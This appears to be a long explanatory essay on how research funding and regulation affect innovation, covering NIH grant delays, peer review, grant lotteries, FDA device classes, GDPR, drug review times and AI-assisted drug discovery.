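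Even researchers who already had grants have had to wait for their money. Scott and Ross (2026), in *Overdue Grant Renewals at NIH and AHRQ*, counted 3,672 projects whose yearly instalment came at least 60 days late between January 2025 and June 2026. NIH handles about 50,000 of these instalments a year, and before 2025 fewer than 1,000 came that late. Researchers had treated the instalments as almost automatic. NIH has no legal obligation to pay beyond the current year, but it nearly always did in the past, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration*.

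Scott and Ross found no clear pattern to which grants were late. They point to new layers of political review and the loss of over 20% of NIH's staff. HealthDay's *Drop in NIH funding delays thousands of studies* adds that the shutdown held up review meetings for months and that NIH now scans proposals with a text-analysis tool before approving them.

The estimates of Tham and colleagues don't apply directly to these delays. A late instalment on an existing grant may alarm staff less than a contested renewal. But a university that can support one laboratory through a funding gap may be unable to support twenty at once.

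The number of awards has also fallen because NIH began in 2025 to pay for more grants in full at the start, a change that may eventually help researchers. From October 2025 to mid-May 2026, it committed $402 million to 601 research grants this way, according to AAMC's *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026).

Suppose an agency with $500 million a year makes 100 new five-year grants each year and pays $1 million a year on each. If it switches to paying for new grants in full up front, it will still owe $400 million on old grants in the first year and can afford only 20 new ones. The number will rise by 20 a year until it is back to 100 in the fifth year. By then the agency will have made 200 fewer awards than it otherwise would have, or two years' worth. From then on it will make as many awards as before, and its researchers will no longer depend on a yearly payment.

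NIH has moved only some of its grants to up-front payment, so the resulting drop there should be smaller. Congress also capped up-front funding in fiscal 2026 at the previous year's level (AAMC, 2026). Paying up front is a sensible protection against late instalments, but it makes grants harder to win for researchers who apply during the change.

### Do short grants make scientists cautious?

A scientist who needs results before the next grant renewal has good reason to choose a project that is sure to produce some. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso examined whether more patient funding leads to different research. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private US organisation that supports people rather than projects. At the time of the study, HHMI appointed scientists for five years, typically renewed their appointments at least once,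 and let them change direction freely.

The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes and worked mainly on NIH grants. It gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier records most resembled those of the HHMI scientists, then tracked how each group's output changed. The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected from this comparison, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also moved into new topics more often.

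HHMI scientists also had about a third more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues interpret this as a sign of greater risk-taking. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because scientists who publish 39% more papers will tend to have more failures as well as more successes. The near-doubling of top papers is stronger evidence, since it far exceeds the rise in papers overall.

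The main difficulty is that HHMI tries to appoint people who are about to do outstanding work, and its judges may have seen promise that didn't yet show in publication records. If so, some of these scientists would have outperformed their peers on any kind of grant. HHMI also gives its scientists generous budgets and prestige, which attracts good students, so the study can't separate the effect of patience from that of money. The 96% is best read as an upper limit on what longer and freer grants could do.

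Applying the result to all scientists would also be risky, because HHMI chooses a small elite who may make better use of freedom than the average grant holder. Regular renewal lets a public agency stop paying for work that has failed, while five more years of support for an unproductive laboratory would take money that could have gone to a newcomer. The study is good evidence for giving more long-term grants to scientists with strong records, but much weaker evidence for giving them to everyone.

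### Can reviewers pick the best proposals?

Long applications and months of review are justified only if panels can tell which proposals will succeed. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH had funded since 1980. Grants with a score one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers, even after accounting for the investigator's record. Reviewers therefore found useful information in the proposals that they could not have got from a list of past publications.

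Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*. They kept only grants that scored in the top fifth, because NIH now funds few proposals below that level. Within this group, scores predicted productivity barely better than chance. The two results are compatible because panels can tell a strong proposal from a mediocre one but can't reliably rank the strong ones.

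*Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (Pier et al., 2018) supports the same conclusion. In this experiment, 43 experienced reviewers assessed 25 cancer proposals under NIH's usual procedure. Two reviewers of the same proposal agreed no more closely than two reviewers of different ones. NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the experiment shows only how hard it is to choose among good proposals. None of these studies can show how rejected proposals would have turned out.

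In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) compared NIH R01 applicants who scored just well enough to get funding with applicants who narrowly missed it. Winning a grant, worth about $1.7 million on average, led to only one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They attribute the small effect to unsuccessful applicants mostly finding money elsewhere.

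Funders have reason not to spend months deciding close cases, because the decision makes little difference to how many papers the applicants publish. This is a poor argument for cutting research budgets, since a rejected applicant can turn to another funder only while other funders have money to spare, and a general cut would leave more applicants competing for it. The result also fits Tham's finding on publications. If losing a grant outright reduces an applicant's papers by about 7%, a delay of a few months should reduce them by less.

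If panels can't rank strong proposals, an agency could reject the weak ones and draw lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand does this for its small Explorer Grants, and the British Academy has tried it for small grants in the humanities and social sciences. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) argue for lotteries on theoretical grounds in *Contest Models Highlight Inherent Inefficiencies of Scientific Funding Competitions*. When an agency funds only a few of the proposals it receives, applicants keep polishing theirs to beat each other, and can use up effort worth as much as the resulting science. In a lottery, polishing a proposal beyond the qualifying standard doesn't improve its chances.

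Applicants save much less time if they must write a full proposal to enter the lottery. A short form, however, would make it easier to apply, especially with AI to help write it, and more applications would lower everyone's odds. Lotteries have so far mostly distributed small sums, so there is little evidence of how they would affect the quality of research if a large agency adopted them.

Funders can also decide faster. Private donors set up Fast Grants in April 2020 to fund research on COVID-19. The application took less than half an hour, and the program initially promised an answer within 48 hours. Its founders surveyed the recipients and reported the results in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (Collison, Cowen and Hsu, 2021). Of those who replied, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend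 their ordinary funding as they liked.

Recipients have reason to speak well of a donor, and there was no comparison group. The programme also depended on slower institutions, because most applicants already had laboratories, staff and safety approvals from other funders and universities. It therefore shows that a funder can make small additional grants to established scientists in days. Such grants would have covered many of the gaps that Tham studied.

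## Does regulation reduce invention?

Grants matter most to scientists in universities, while firms mostly pay for their own research. Regulators are often the institutions that affect firms' research most, because they decide what a firm may sell and how it must treat its workers, customers and their data. A firm develops a new product if it expects the profit to exceed the cost, so a rule can discourage invention by raising the cost or encourage it by raising the profit.

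Many compliance costs are the same for a small product as for a large one. If approval costs $20 million, a product that would otherwise earn $500 million loses 4% of its profit, and nobody develops one that would earn $15 million. A large firm can use the same lawyers and regulatory specialists for dozens of products, while a start-up has to recover their cost from its first product.

Delay is also harder on start-ups than on established firms. Start-ups rarely have income from another product to pay wages while they wait for approval, so they need more money from investors. If they don't know which tests the regulator will require, they can't tell investors how much they need or for how long.

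But rules can also enlarge a market by giving customers a reason to trust a new product. Suppose seven in ten new devices work and are worth $1,000 each to a patient, while the other three each do $1,500 of harm. A patient who can't tell them apart should pay no more than $250 (0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 1,500). If a regulator keeps the bad ones off the market, the patient will pay up to $1,000. In *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) give the example of restaurants, where health rules could make people more willing to eat somewhere new. Clear standards also help, because a firm that knows which tests it must pass can design for them.

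### French firms that stop at 49 employees

In France in the 1990s and 2000s, a company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council with a minimum budget, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. Many firms seem to have stayed below 50 employees to avoid these duties. The number of French firms rises just below 50 employees and then drops sharply, which doesn't happen in the US.

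Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, examined whether these firms also avoided inventing. They matched patents to tax records from 1994 to 2007 for about 182,000 firms that had 10 to 100 employees at the start. The share of firms with a patent rose steadily with size, dipped just below 50 employees, then rose again more slowly.

The dip could have another cause, since a firm that is content to stay at 49 employees may be less ambitious anyway. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at how manufacturers responded when demand grew in their export markets. For example, a firm that already sold cars to China in 2000 gained from a boom there that it had done nothing to cause. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents, but this response disappeared among firms with 45 to 49 employees.

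To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues built a model in which the rules act like a tax of about 2.6% on the profits of every firm above the threshold. Even a tax this small can take much of what a firm just below the threshold would gain by crossing it. Suppose a firm with 49 employees earns €1 million a year and could earn another €60,000 from a new product that needs three more workers. The tax would then apply to the whole €1.06 million and cost nearly €28,000, almost half the gain. A firm with 60 employees already pays the tax, so it would lose only 2.6% of the gain from a new product.

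In the model, innovation per product is proportional to the square of the gain from adding another product. Regulation reduces that gain by 2.6% for firms well above the threshold, so they innovate about 5% less ((1 − 0.026)² ≈ 0.95). Firms about to cross the threshold cut back much more. Across all firms, and including the effect of fewer new firms, the total loss is 5.7% of French innovation. That would lower economic growth from about 1.7% to 1.6% a year.

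The 5.7% estimate is much less certain than the dip below 50. It depends on how much more slowly patents rise with firm size above the threshold than below it, and the difference between the two slopes is smaller than its standard error. When Aghion and colleagues ran the model with a range of plausible slopes, half of the results fell between about 1% and 10.5%, and a quarter fell below that range.

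Most of the missing inventions were minor. Patents in the top tenth by later citations hardly dipped among firms just below 50 employees, perhaps because a very valuable invention justifies the cost of crossing the threshold. Firms near the threshold also kept responding to higher demand with patents for automation, which let them produce more without hiring. Allowing for the difference between major and minor inventions reduces the estimated loss only slightly, to 5.3%, because small improvements have value too.

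These figures don't include what workers gained from the rules. In an earlier summary of the research, *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* (2021), the same economists accept that the rules could still be worthwhile if society values job security highly enough.

### Lighter rules for familiar medical devices

The French rules made growth more expensive, but they didn't stop anyone from selling a new product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, can block the sale of one. It puts each type of device into one of three risk classes.

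| Class | Risk | What the maker usually has to do | Average cost of meeting FDA requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Register the factory | Little |
| II | Moderate | Show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | $24 million |
| III | High | Prove safety and effectiveness with clinical evidence | $75 million |

The cost estimates come from a 2010 survey of about 200 mostly young firms, which had some reason to complain. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class after gaining enough experience with it. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, used these moves as natural experiments. Twelve types of device, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, moved from Class III to Class II. Many more, such as ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998.

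The comparison would mislead if FDA had picked devices that were about to improve anyway. Rogers left out moves that manufacturers had asked for, since a firm may petition for lighter rules when it has a new product ready. The timing of the other moves seems to have depended more on procedure than on technology. FDA took ten years to announce the change for daily-wear lenses, partly because the evidence it needed was in manufacturers' confidential applications. Extended-wear lenses stayed in Class III, so they could serve as one comparison. Rogers also compared each device type with the two most similar types that never moved, and with types that moved later. The groups showed no sign of diverging before the moves.

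After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents rose by about 140% and submissions of new devices to FDA by about 315%, relative to the closest matches. For a typical device type, patents increased from about eight a year to 20, and submissions from one a year to four. Firms new to FDA went from submitting a device of each type about once every 14 years to about once every two years. Submissions from the least experienced firms rose by roughly 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. This pattern is what one would expect if the cost and complexity of approval had kept newcomers out.

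Some of the extra submissions were probably existing products, including devices already on sale in Europe. The patents are better evidence of new invention because they increased gradually over several years. Rogers found no sign that firms had moved their research from similar devices. The new patents also received more citations and had a higher market value than earlier ones, so the stricter rules seem to have held back valuable inventions as well as minor ones, unlike in France. This is perhaps because a $75 million approval process can wipe out the profit even on a good idea.

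Moves from Class II to Class I had smaller effects. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%. Total patents rose by about 63% relative to the closest matches, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Rogers reports that the price of outpatient procedures using these devices fell by 32%, but that figure is a change of 0.32 in the logarithm of price, which is a fall of about 27%. The estimate also covers only 15 types of device, which Rogers matched to procedures with a language model. When professional medical coders did the matching, which covered 48 types, the estimated fall was about 13%. Prices probably fell, but it is unclear by how much.

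### Were the devices still safe?

To measure safety, Rogers counted reports to the FDA of deaths, hospitalisations and life-threatening events. Moving devices from Class III to Class II led to no consistent change in these reports across the three comparison groups. But relative to the closest matches, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year for each type of device, a statistically significant increase from a very low starting point. Patients were probably using more of these devices by then, so each device may have been no more dangerous than before. Rogers couldn't check this because the insurance records covered too few of the devices.

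By contrast, Rogers estimates that moving devices from Class II to Class I, which ended FDA review, reduced hospitalisations by 61% to 71%. Rogers's explanation is that the threat of lawsuits took the place of review. FDA clearance had given manufacturers a legal defence when injured patients sued, and losing it gave them more reason to prevent injuries. Large firms improved safety the most, which fits this account, since a small firm can escape a large damages award by going bankrupt.

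Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier draft, suggests that a change in the data could be distorting the result. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports only in 1996, when many of the moves to Class I took place. Before the moves, each of these device types had about 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year, yet the estimated fall is about 1.8 a year. The estimated fall can exceed the starting level only because reports about the comparison devices rose steeply over the same period. If the new reporting affected the two groups differently, it could account for some or all of the apparent improvement.

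Rogers has two good replies. Serious reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell, even though the 1996 change didn't affect them. And from about seven years after the moves, these devices were recalled at roughly half the rate of the comparison group.

A third reply is weaker. In 2015 FDA moved more than 200 further types of device from Class II to Class I, and injuries didn't change. Court rulings had already removed the legal protection for most of these devices, so Rogers takes the result as support for the liability explanation. But we would expect the same result if the improvement in the 1990s came from the change in reporting, because manufacturers' reports were already in the database by 2015. There is fairly good evidence that ending FDA review of these low-risk devices did no harm, but weaker evidence that it made them safer.

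Lighter rules also seem to be safer for older types of device, whose weaknesses doctors and engineers have had time to discover. Rogers compared the change in the share of injury reports that were serious after each move with the device type's age. On average, after moves from Class III to II, the share rose for device types younger than about 30 years and fell for older ones. For moves from Class II to I, the dividing age was 63 years. More than 80% of Class III device types are already over 30 years old.

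These ages are too rough to use as legal limits. They come from straight lines fitted to noisy estimates, and with another measure of safety, the link with age for devices moved to Class I could easily be due to chance. Rogers also estimates the benefit of lighter rules at about $53 million a year for each device type, by converting extra patents into value for society. Fiedler questioned a similar conversion in the earlier draft, partly because it might not account for the cost of the extra research.

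### The first device of its kind

All these results apply to established devices that FDA had already judged safe enough for lighter rules. Fiedler doubts that the large effects of leaving Class III would carry over to the devices still in it, because the devices that left were so different from the rest. The results also can't show how FDA review affects the first device of a new kind, with which regulators have the least experience.

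Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School studied medical device approvals using 30 years of FDA records. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, Stern found that the first device of a kind spent about 34% longer in the approval process than the next one, a delay of just over seven months. This cost the pioneer at least 7% of its expected lifetime revenue from the product. Firms short of money were 25% to 52% less common among pioneers than among the firms that followed them.

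Stern's evidence suggests that the delay came from uncertainty, among both firms and FDA, about what evidence a firm should collect and how FDA should judge it, and that FDA understood the new technology well enough. After FDA published guidance on nine kinds of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or six months. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, since an agency can write guidance only once it has learned how to assess a device. Still, publishing guidance earlier would take few resources and wouldn't weaken any test, so delay caused by a lack of guidance looks like an institutional failure.

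The tests are easier to defend. In 2020 the economists Matthew Grennan and Robert Town compared the US with Europe, where heart stents needed less testing and reached patients sooner. They concluded that American requirements were close to the best balance between learning about new stents and delaying access to them, and that Europe would have gained from more testing. Rogers also accepts the case for strict review of high-risk, groundbreaking devices.

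### Privacy law and carbon prices

Most apps don't need a regulator's approval, but a rule can still raise the cost of launching one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, required developers to protect users' personal data and limited how they could use it. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47%.

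The new apps that never appeared are a bigger concern than the ones developers withdrew. Users may not lose much when a developer withdraws an app that earns too little to justify the paperwork. But developers can't easily predict which new apps will succeed, so higher costs deter some that would have become popular. The number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the number of new apps. In France, by contrast, firms apparently could tell which inventions were worth the trouble, and the most important ones survived. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce consumers' benefit from apps by about a third, before counting any gain in privacy.

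These figures may well overstate the law's effect. It applies to any developer with users in the EU, wherever they are based, so there was no obvious group of unaffected apps for comparison. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in a *Response* to the paper, argue that the number of exits is probably too high for this reason, and that other factors may explain the disappearances better. A 2019 survey of 650 German developers does suggest that the law had some effect. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed any developers who had already left the business.

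Some rules make invention more profitable. Under the EU's carbon market, power stations and large factories must hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can trade these permits. A firm that finds a cleaner process can therefore buy fewer permits or sell its spare ones. The system covers only plants above a certain size, and *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) uses this cutoff to estimate its effect on regulated firms. The system led these firms to file up to 10% more low-carbon patents, without filing fewer for other technologies. Firms outside the system didn't change their patenting, so the total number of low-carbon patents in Europe rose by only about 1%.

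The carbon market rewards any method of cutting emissions, including ones that regulators haven't thought of. GDPR may also have encouraged some inventions that a count of apps would miss, such as better ways to protect personal data.

### Why regulation doesn't explain the decline in start-ups

Regulation sharply reduced invention for some medical devices, and it might also help explain why the US economy has become less dynamic. The share of business sites that were new each year fell from 13.7% in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession, while the volume of federal regulation kept growing. Goldschlag and Tabarrok tested the connection with RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and estimates which industries each passage affects. By this measure, waste management is regulated more than ten times as heavily as courier services.

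Start-ups and job turnover declined in heavily and lightly regulated industries alike. If federal rules had caused the decline, it should have been worse in the industries with the most regulation, but Goldschlag and Tabarrok found no significant relationship with regulation. The result held when they allowed for delayed effects and for rules that affect an industry through its suppliers.

Particular rules could still have large effects. The French threshold, for example, applied throughout the years that Aghion and colleagues studied, so it could have kept innovation about 6% lower without making it fall from one year to the next. Some effects are too narrow to show up in national figures. Class III contains only about 2% of the device categories that the FDA regulates, so even a doubling of invention there would hardly affect the number of American start-ups. Where some rules discourage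 new firms and others help them, the effects partly cancel out.

Start-ups are also a poor measure of invention. Fort and colleagues found that patents per research dollar rose across American firms during the same decades. Counting words is a rough way to measure regulation, too. Moving a device from Class III to Class II may hardly change the number of "musts" in federal regulations, but it saves a manufacturer about $50 million, according to survey figures that Rogers cites.

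Goldschlag and Tabarrok also consider the economist Mancur Olson's theory that rules accumulate until they slow the whole economy, even though each one seems reasonable on its own. Their results are evidence against this theory for federal rules, because industries with few federal rules also slowed down. But RegData leaves out state and local rules, such as building permits, so those could still have contributed to the decline.

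## Why does a new drug take so long, and can AI shorten the wait?

The FDA requires full clinical evidence for every new kind of drug, but for only a small share of medical devices. Developing such a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, according to The Next Web (2026).

| Step | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and preclinical work | Researchers choose a target in the body, find a molecule that acts on it, and test the molecule in the laboratory | 4 to 5 years |
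| Phase 1 trial | 20 to 100 people take the drug, to find a safe dose | Several months |
| Phase 2 trial | Up to several hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work | Several months to 2 years |
| Phase 3 trial | 300 to 3,000 patients take part, to compare it with the alternative | 1 to 4 years |
| FDA review | The agency examines the evidence and decides | About 10 months |

The trial figures are the FDA's, from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, and the discovery figure is from the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. A drug takes about seven years on average to get from phase 1 to approval, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *How Changes to Funding for the NIH … Would Affect the Development of New Drugs* (2025). The steps themselves often take less time than that, but firms also need time between trials to analyse results, raise money and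 plan the next trial.

### Fewer drugs for each research dollar

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) with "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline is about 7% a year, much the same as Bloom and colleagues found in chip research.

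The fall has eased over the past decade. Teslo credits better prediction of which drugs will work, partly through genetics, and a shift towards cancer and rare diseases, where the FDA often asks for less evidence because patients have few alternatives. So some of the improvement may come from lower evidence requirements rather than better research.

Many economists have blamed regulation for the long decline, especially a 1962 US law. Congress passed it after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Until then, a firm had to show only that its drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA raised no objection within a set period. The new law also required controlled studies showing that the drug worked, and made firms wait for explicit approval.

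In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much this law had harmed or helped patients. Firms introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. Peltzman used the earlier data to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to it. He found little benefit to offset the loss, because ineffective drugs didn't seem to have taken much of the market before 1962. He calculated that the net harm to patients was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on their spending on medicines.

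This is a before-and-after comparison of a rule that applied to every firm at once, so it can't separate the law's effect from the effects of anything else that changed. The number of new drugs had already started to fall before 1962, and thalidomide would probably have made firms and doctors more cautious even if Congress had done nothing. Henry Grabowski and colleagues later used Britain as a comparison, because it was slower to require proof that drugs worked. They found that the productivity of drug research fell about threefold in Britain during the 1960s and sixfold in the US. If the difference was due to regulation, American rules doubled the cost of a new drug, which is a large effect but much smaller than the whole American decline.

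Peltzman also judged whether drugs worked by whether doctors kept buying them, and doctors can be wrong. When the government re-examined about 3,400 products that had gone on sale before the law, it found no good evidence that roughly 1,000 of them worked. The law probably deprived patients of some useful drugs, but it also removed many more useless ones than Peltzman's method could detect. And the law can't explain Eroom's law, because the decline began before it passed and continued for decades afterwards.

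### What would nine more months of review cost?

Since 1992, drug firms have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines. The median review took 26.6 months between 1980 and 1992 and has taken 10.0 months since 2012, according to Rodriguez-Monguio, Seoane-Vazquez and Powers, in *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals, Regulatory Pathways, and Review Time*. Reviews have also become more predictable, with the middle half of review times now spanning about four months instead of almost two years. Over the same period, approvals rose from 23 a year to 47.

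Ten months is less than a tenth of the time it takes to develop a drug. In 2025 members of Congress asked the Congressional Budget Office what would happen if review took nine months longer, or if NIH lost 10% of its funding.

The office expects the FDA to approve about 44 new drugs a year under current law. If review suddenly took nine months longer, only three months' worth of drugs, about 11, would reach the market in the first year. The other 33 would slip into the second year, and some of that year's drugs would slip into the third. From the second year on, the FDA would again approve about 44 drugs a year, each nine months late.

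The second effect is permanent but builds slowly. Investors want a return for waiting, so at 10% a year, nine more months would add about $37 million to the cost of a drug whose trials cost $500 million. Some drugs would no longer be worth developing. Firms would still finish most drugs already in late trials, so the loss of new drugs would take more than a decade to reach its full size.

A cut to NIH funding would take even longer to affect new drugs. The office estimates that giving outside researchers 10% less NIH money for preclinical work would eventually reduce the number of drugs ready for phase 1 by 4.5%, with the full drop taking 12 years. Drugs then need about seven more years to get from phase 1 to approval, so the full effect on new drugs would come only in the third decade after the cut.

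| Fewer new drugs | Nine more months of review | 10% less NIH money for outside preclinical research |
|---|---|---|
| First decade | 3 | 1 |
| Second decade | 10 | 9 |
| Third decade | 10 | 20 |
| Full effect | About 2% | About 4.5% |

Slower review does more damage than the NIH cut in the first ten years, but the cut eventually prevents twice as many new drugs as slower review does. The estimate for the NIH cut depends on which projects would lose funding. The cut would do less harm if reviewers could reliably identify the weakest projects, but grant panels can't rank strong proposals well.

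The 2% estimate is probably too low because the office didn't count the patent time lost during review. A patent keeps running while the FDA considers a drug, so a longer review leaves the firm less time to sell the drug without competition. The office also counted all drugs equally, regardless of their value or safety. Still, if shortening review has about as large an effect as lengthening it, cutting review from ten months to one would add only about one new drug a year.

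*Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) looked for the same effect in drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2005. Review took 466 days on average, but much longer for some diseases than for others. For every extra two and a half months of review, firms had about one fewer drug in development. At that rate, nine more months would mean three or four fewer drugs in development for each group of diseases. Most drugs in development never reach the market, so the loss of approved drugs would be much smaller. The result points in the same direction as the budget office's estimate, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the FDA may take longer over diseases that are hard to treat, which firms would avoid anyway.

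### Why firms avoid long trials

A patent lasts 20 years, and a drug firm usually applies for one when it discovers the molecule, years before it can sell the drug. If trials and review take 8 years, the firm has 12 years of sales without competition, but if they take 18, it has only two. Firms may also be more impatient than society as a whole, for instance because managers want results while they are still in the job. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) examined whether firms therefore neglect drugs that need long trials.

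Nobody can observe how long the trials that firms decided not to run would have lasted. In cancer, however, how long patients survive is a good indication of how long a trial would take, because it usually has to show that a drug helps people live longer. A drug company funded a three-year trial in advanced prostate cancer, while the US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in early prostate cancer.

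Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 to survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. They found almost 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread through the body, where about 10% of patients survive for five years, and about 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, where about 70% do. Fewer than 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer.

This could mean that early cancers are harder to study or that drugs for them are less profitable. Budish and colleagues tested this with leukaemias and lymphomas. For these blood cancers, the FDA often accepts a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement, such as a blood cell count, used in place of survival, so a trial can be short even if patients live for many years. Among blood cancers, those with better survival did not have fewer trials. For patients who die quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, blood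 cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. If blood cancers were simply easier or more profitable to treat, they should have had more trials for these patients too. From this comparison, Budish and colleagues estimate that each extra year before a drug reaches the market reduces research investment by 7% to 23%.

Some of that reduction is sensible, since anyone would rather have a cure sooner. But private firms avoided long trials more than public funders did. With each 10-point rise in the five-year survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by about 9% and the number of privately funded ones by about 13%. Public funders paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials with a known funder that lasted more than 20 years.

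To estimate what patients lost, Budish and colleagues calculated how much longer they would have lived if survival for other cancers had improved as much as it did for comparable blood cancers between 1973 and 2003. The average patient would have gained about one year of life, for a total of about 890,000 years among Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone. The margin of error for that total runs from about 70,000 to 1.7 million years, and the calculation assumes that extra research on other cancers would have been as productive as research on blood cancers.

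If each year of delay reduces investment by 7% to 23%, a nine-month delay would reduce it by about 5% to 17%. That is far more than the 2% fall in new drugs that the Congressional Budget Office expects from slower review. The two estimates are partly compatible, because firms drop their least promising projects first, and many of those would have failed anyway. The office also left out lost patent time, which explains some of the gap. Under either estimate, shortening a trial by several years would help much more than shortening a ten-month review.

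A surrogate helps only if it predicts whether patients get better. Heart disease has good surrogates because the publicly funded Framingham Heart Study followed people for decades and linked the disease to high blood pressure and cholesterol. The FDA came to accept both as endpoints, and firms used them to win approval for most of the main heart drugs. A single firm had little reason to pay for such a study, because its rivals would have benefited just as much.

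### Which parts of a trial could go faster?

Suppose a phase 3 trial has to follow each of 300 patients for a year. Signing contracts with hospitals takes nine months, and finding the patients takes another 18. The trial then lasts 39 months, though studying the disease in each patient takes only 12. If contracts took three months and recruitment nine, the trial would finish in two years and produce the same evidence.

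The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, that the biggest costs are in phase 2 and 3 trials, where firms must negotiate with hundreds or thousands of sites around the world, enrol patients and monitor the data. He blames contractors and built-in inefficiencies as well as regulation.

Rules also add time and cost, sometimes before any trial begins. Teslo gives the example of "baby KJ", an infant whom doctors saved with a gene-editing treatment made for that child alone. The scientists know how to do the same for other children but can't easily afford to, partly because of manufacturing regulations.

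Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines, is the best evidence of how much a government can shorten vaccine development. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020 and received emergency authorisation nine months later. The malaria vaccine RTS,S, by comparison, spent 17 years in trials. Moderna still ran all three trial phases, but it overlapped them and enrolled 30,000 people in the last one in about three months. The government paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so supply was ready soon after the results.

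Some of the speed came from how fast COVID-19 was spreading. A vaccine trial can report once enough volunteers have fallen ill, which took only a few months. The FDA still wanted about two months of safety data after the final dose. The programme also concentrated money, staff and public attention on a handful of vaccines, which no country could do for every drug at once. Warp Speed therefore shows that much of the normal wait is for money, contracts and volunteers, but not that a trial for a slow disease could finish in nine months.

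China has made a more lasting change. Before 2015, firms there often waited more than a year for permission to start a trial. Since 2018 they have been able to start if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. According to Teslo, Chinese companies now account for more than half of big Western drug firms' licensing deals, compared with none a decade ago. Teslo treats China's experience as a natural experiment in the value of faster trials.

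China's reform is an imperfect natural experiment, because Chinese biotechnology also gained investors and foreign-trained scientists over the same years. The US had long allowed trials to begin after 30 days if regulators did not object, so the reform removed a disadvantage for Chinese firms rather than giving them an advantage over American ones. If China now runs trials faster than the US, the more likely reasons are lower costs and large hospitals that can find patients quickly. In that case, recruitment would be a better target for US reform than permission to start trials.

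### What trials give in return

Most drugs that enter trials turn out not to be good enough. According to FDA figures quoted by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25% to 30% from phase 3. At those rates, about six of every 100 drugs that enter trials succeed. The phase 3 figure looks too low, since industry data usually show more than half of drugs passing. The Next Web puts the overall failure rate at about 90%, or ten successes in every 100. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts a cancer drug's chance of getting through all three phases below 5%.

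If the FDA had approved drugs after phase 1, doctors would have had 70 new drugs, about 60 of which would otherwise have been dropped during later trials. Firms drop some drugs for commercial reasons, so not all of the 60 would have been useless or dangerous, but doctors would have had no reliable way to tell which ones were. The later trials are slow and expensive, but they produce very valuable information that nobody can yet get any other way.

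### How have AI-designed drugs done?

AI has made drug discovery faster. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and then to design a molecule, now called rentosertib. This took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. More typical projects save less time, and The Next Web puts the reduction in early discovery at 30% to 40%.

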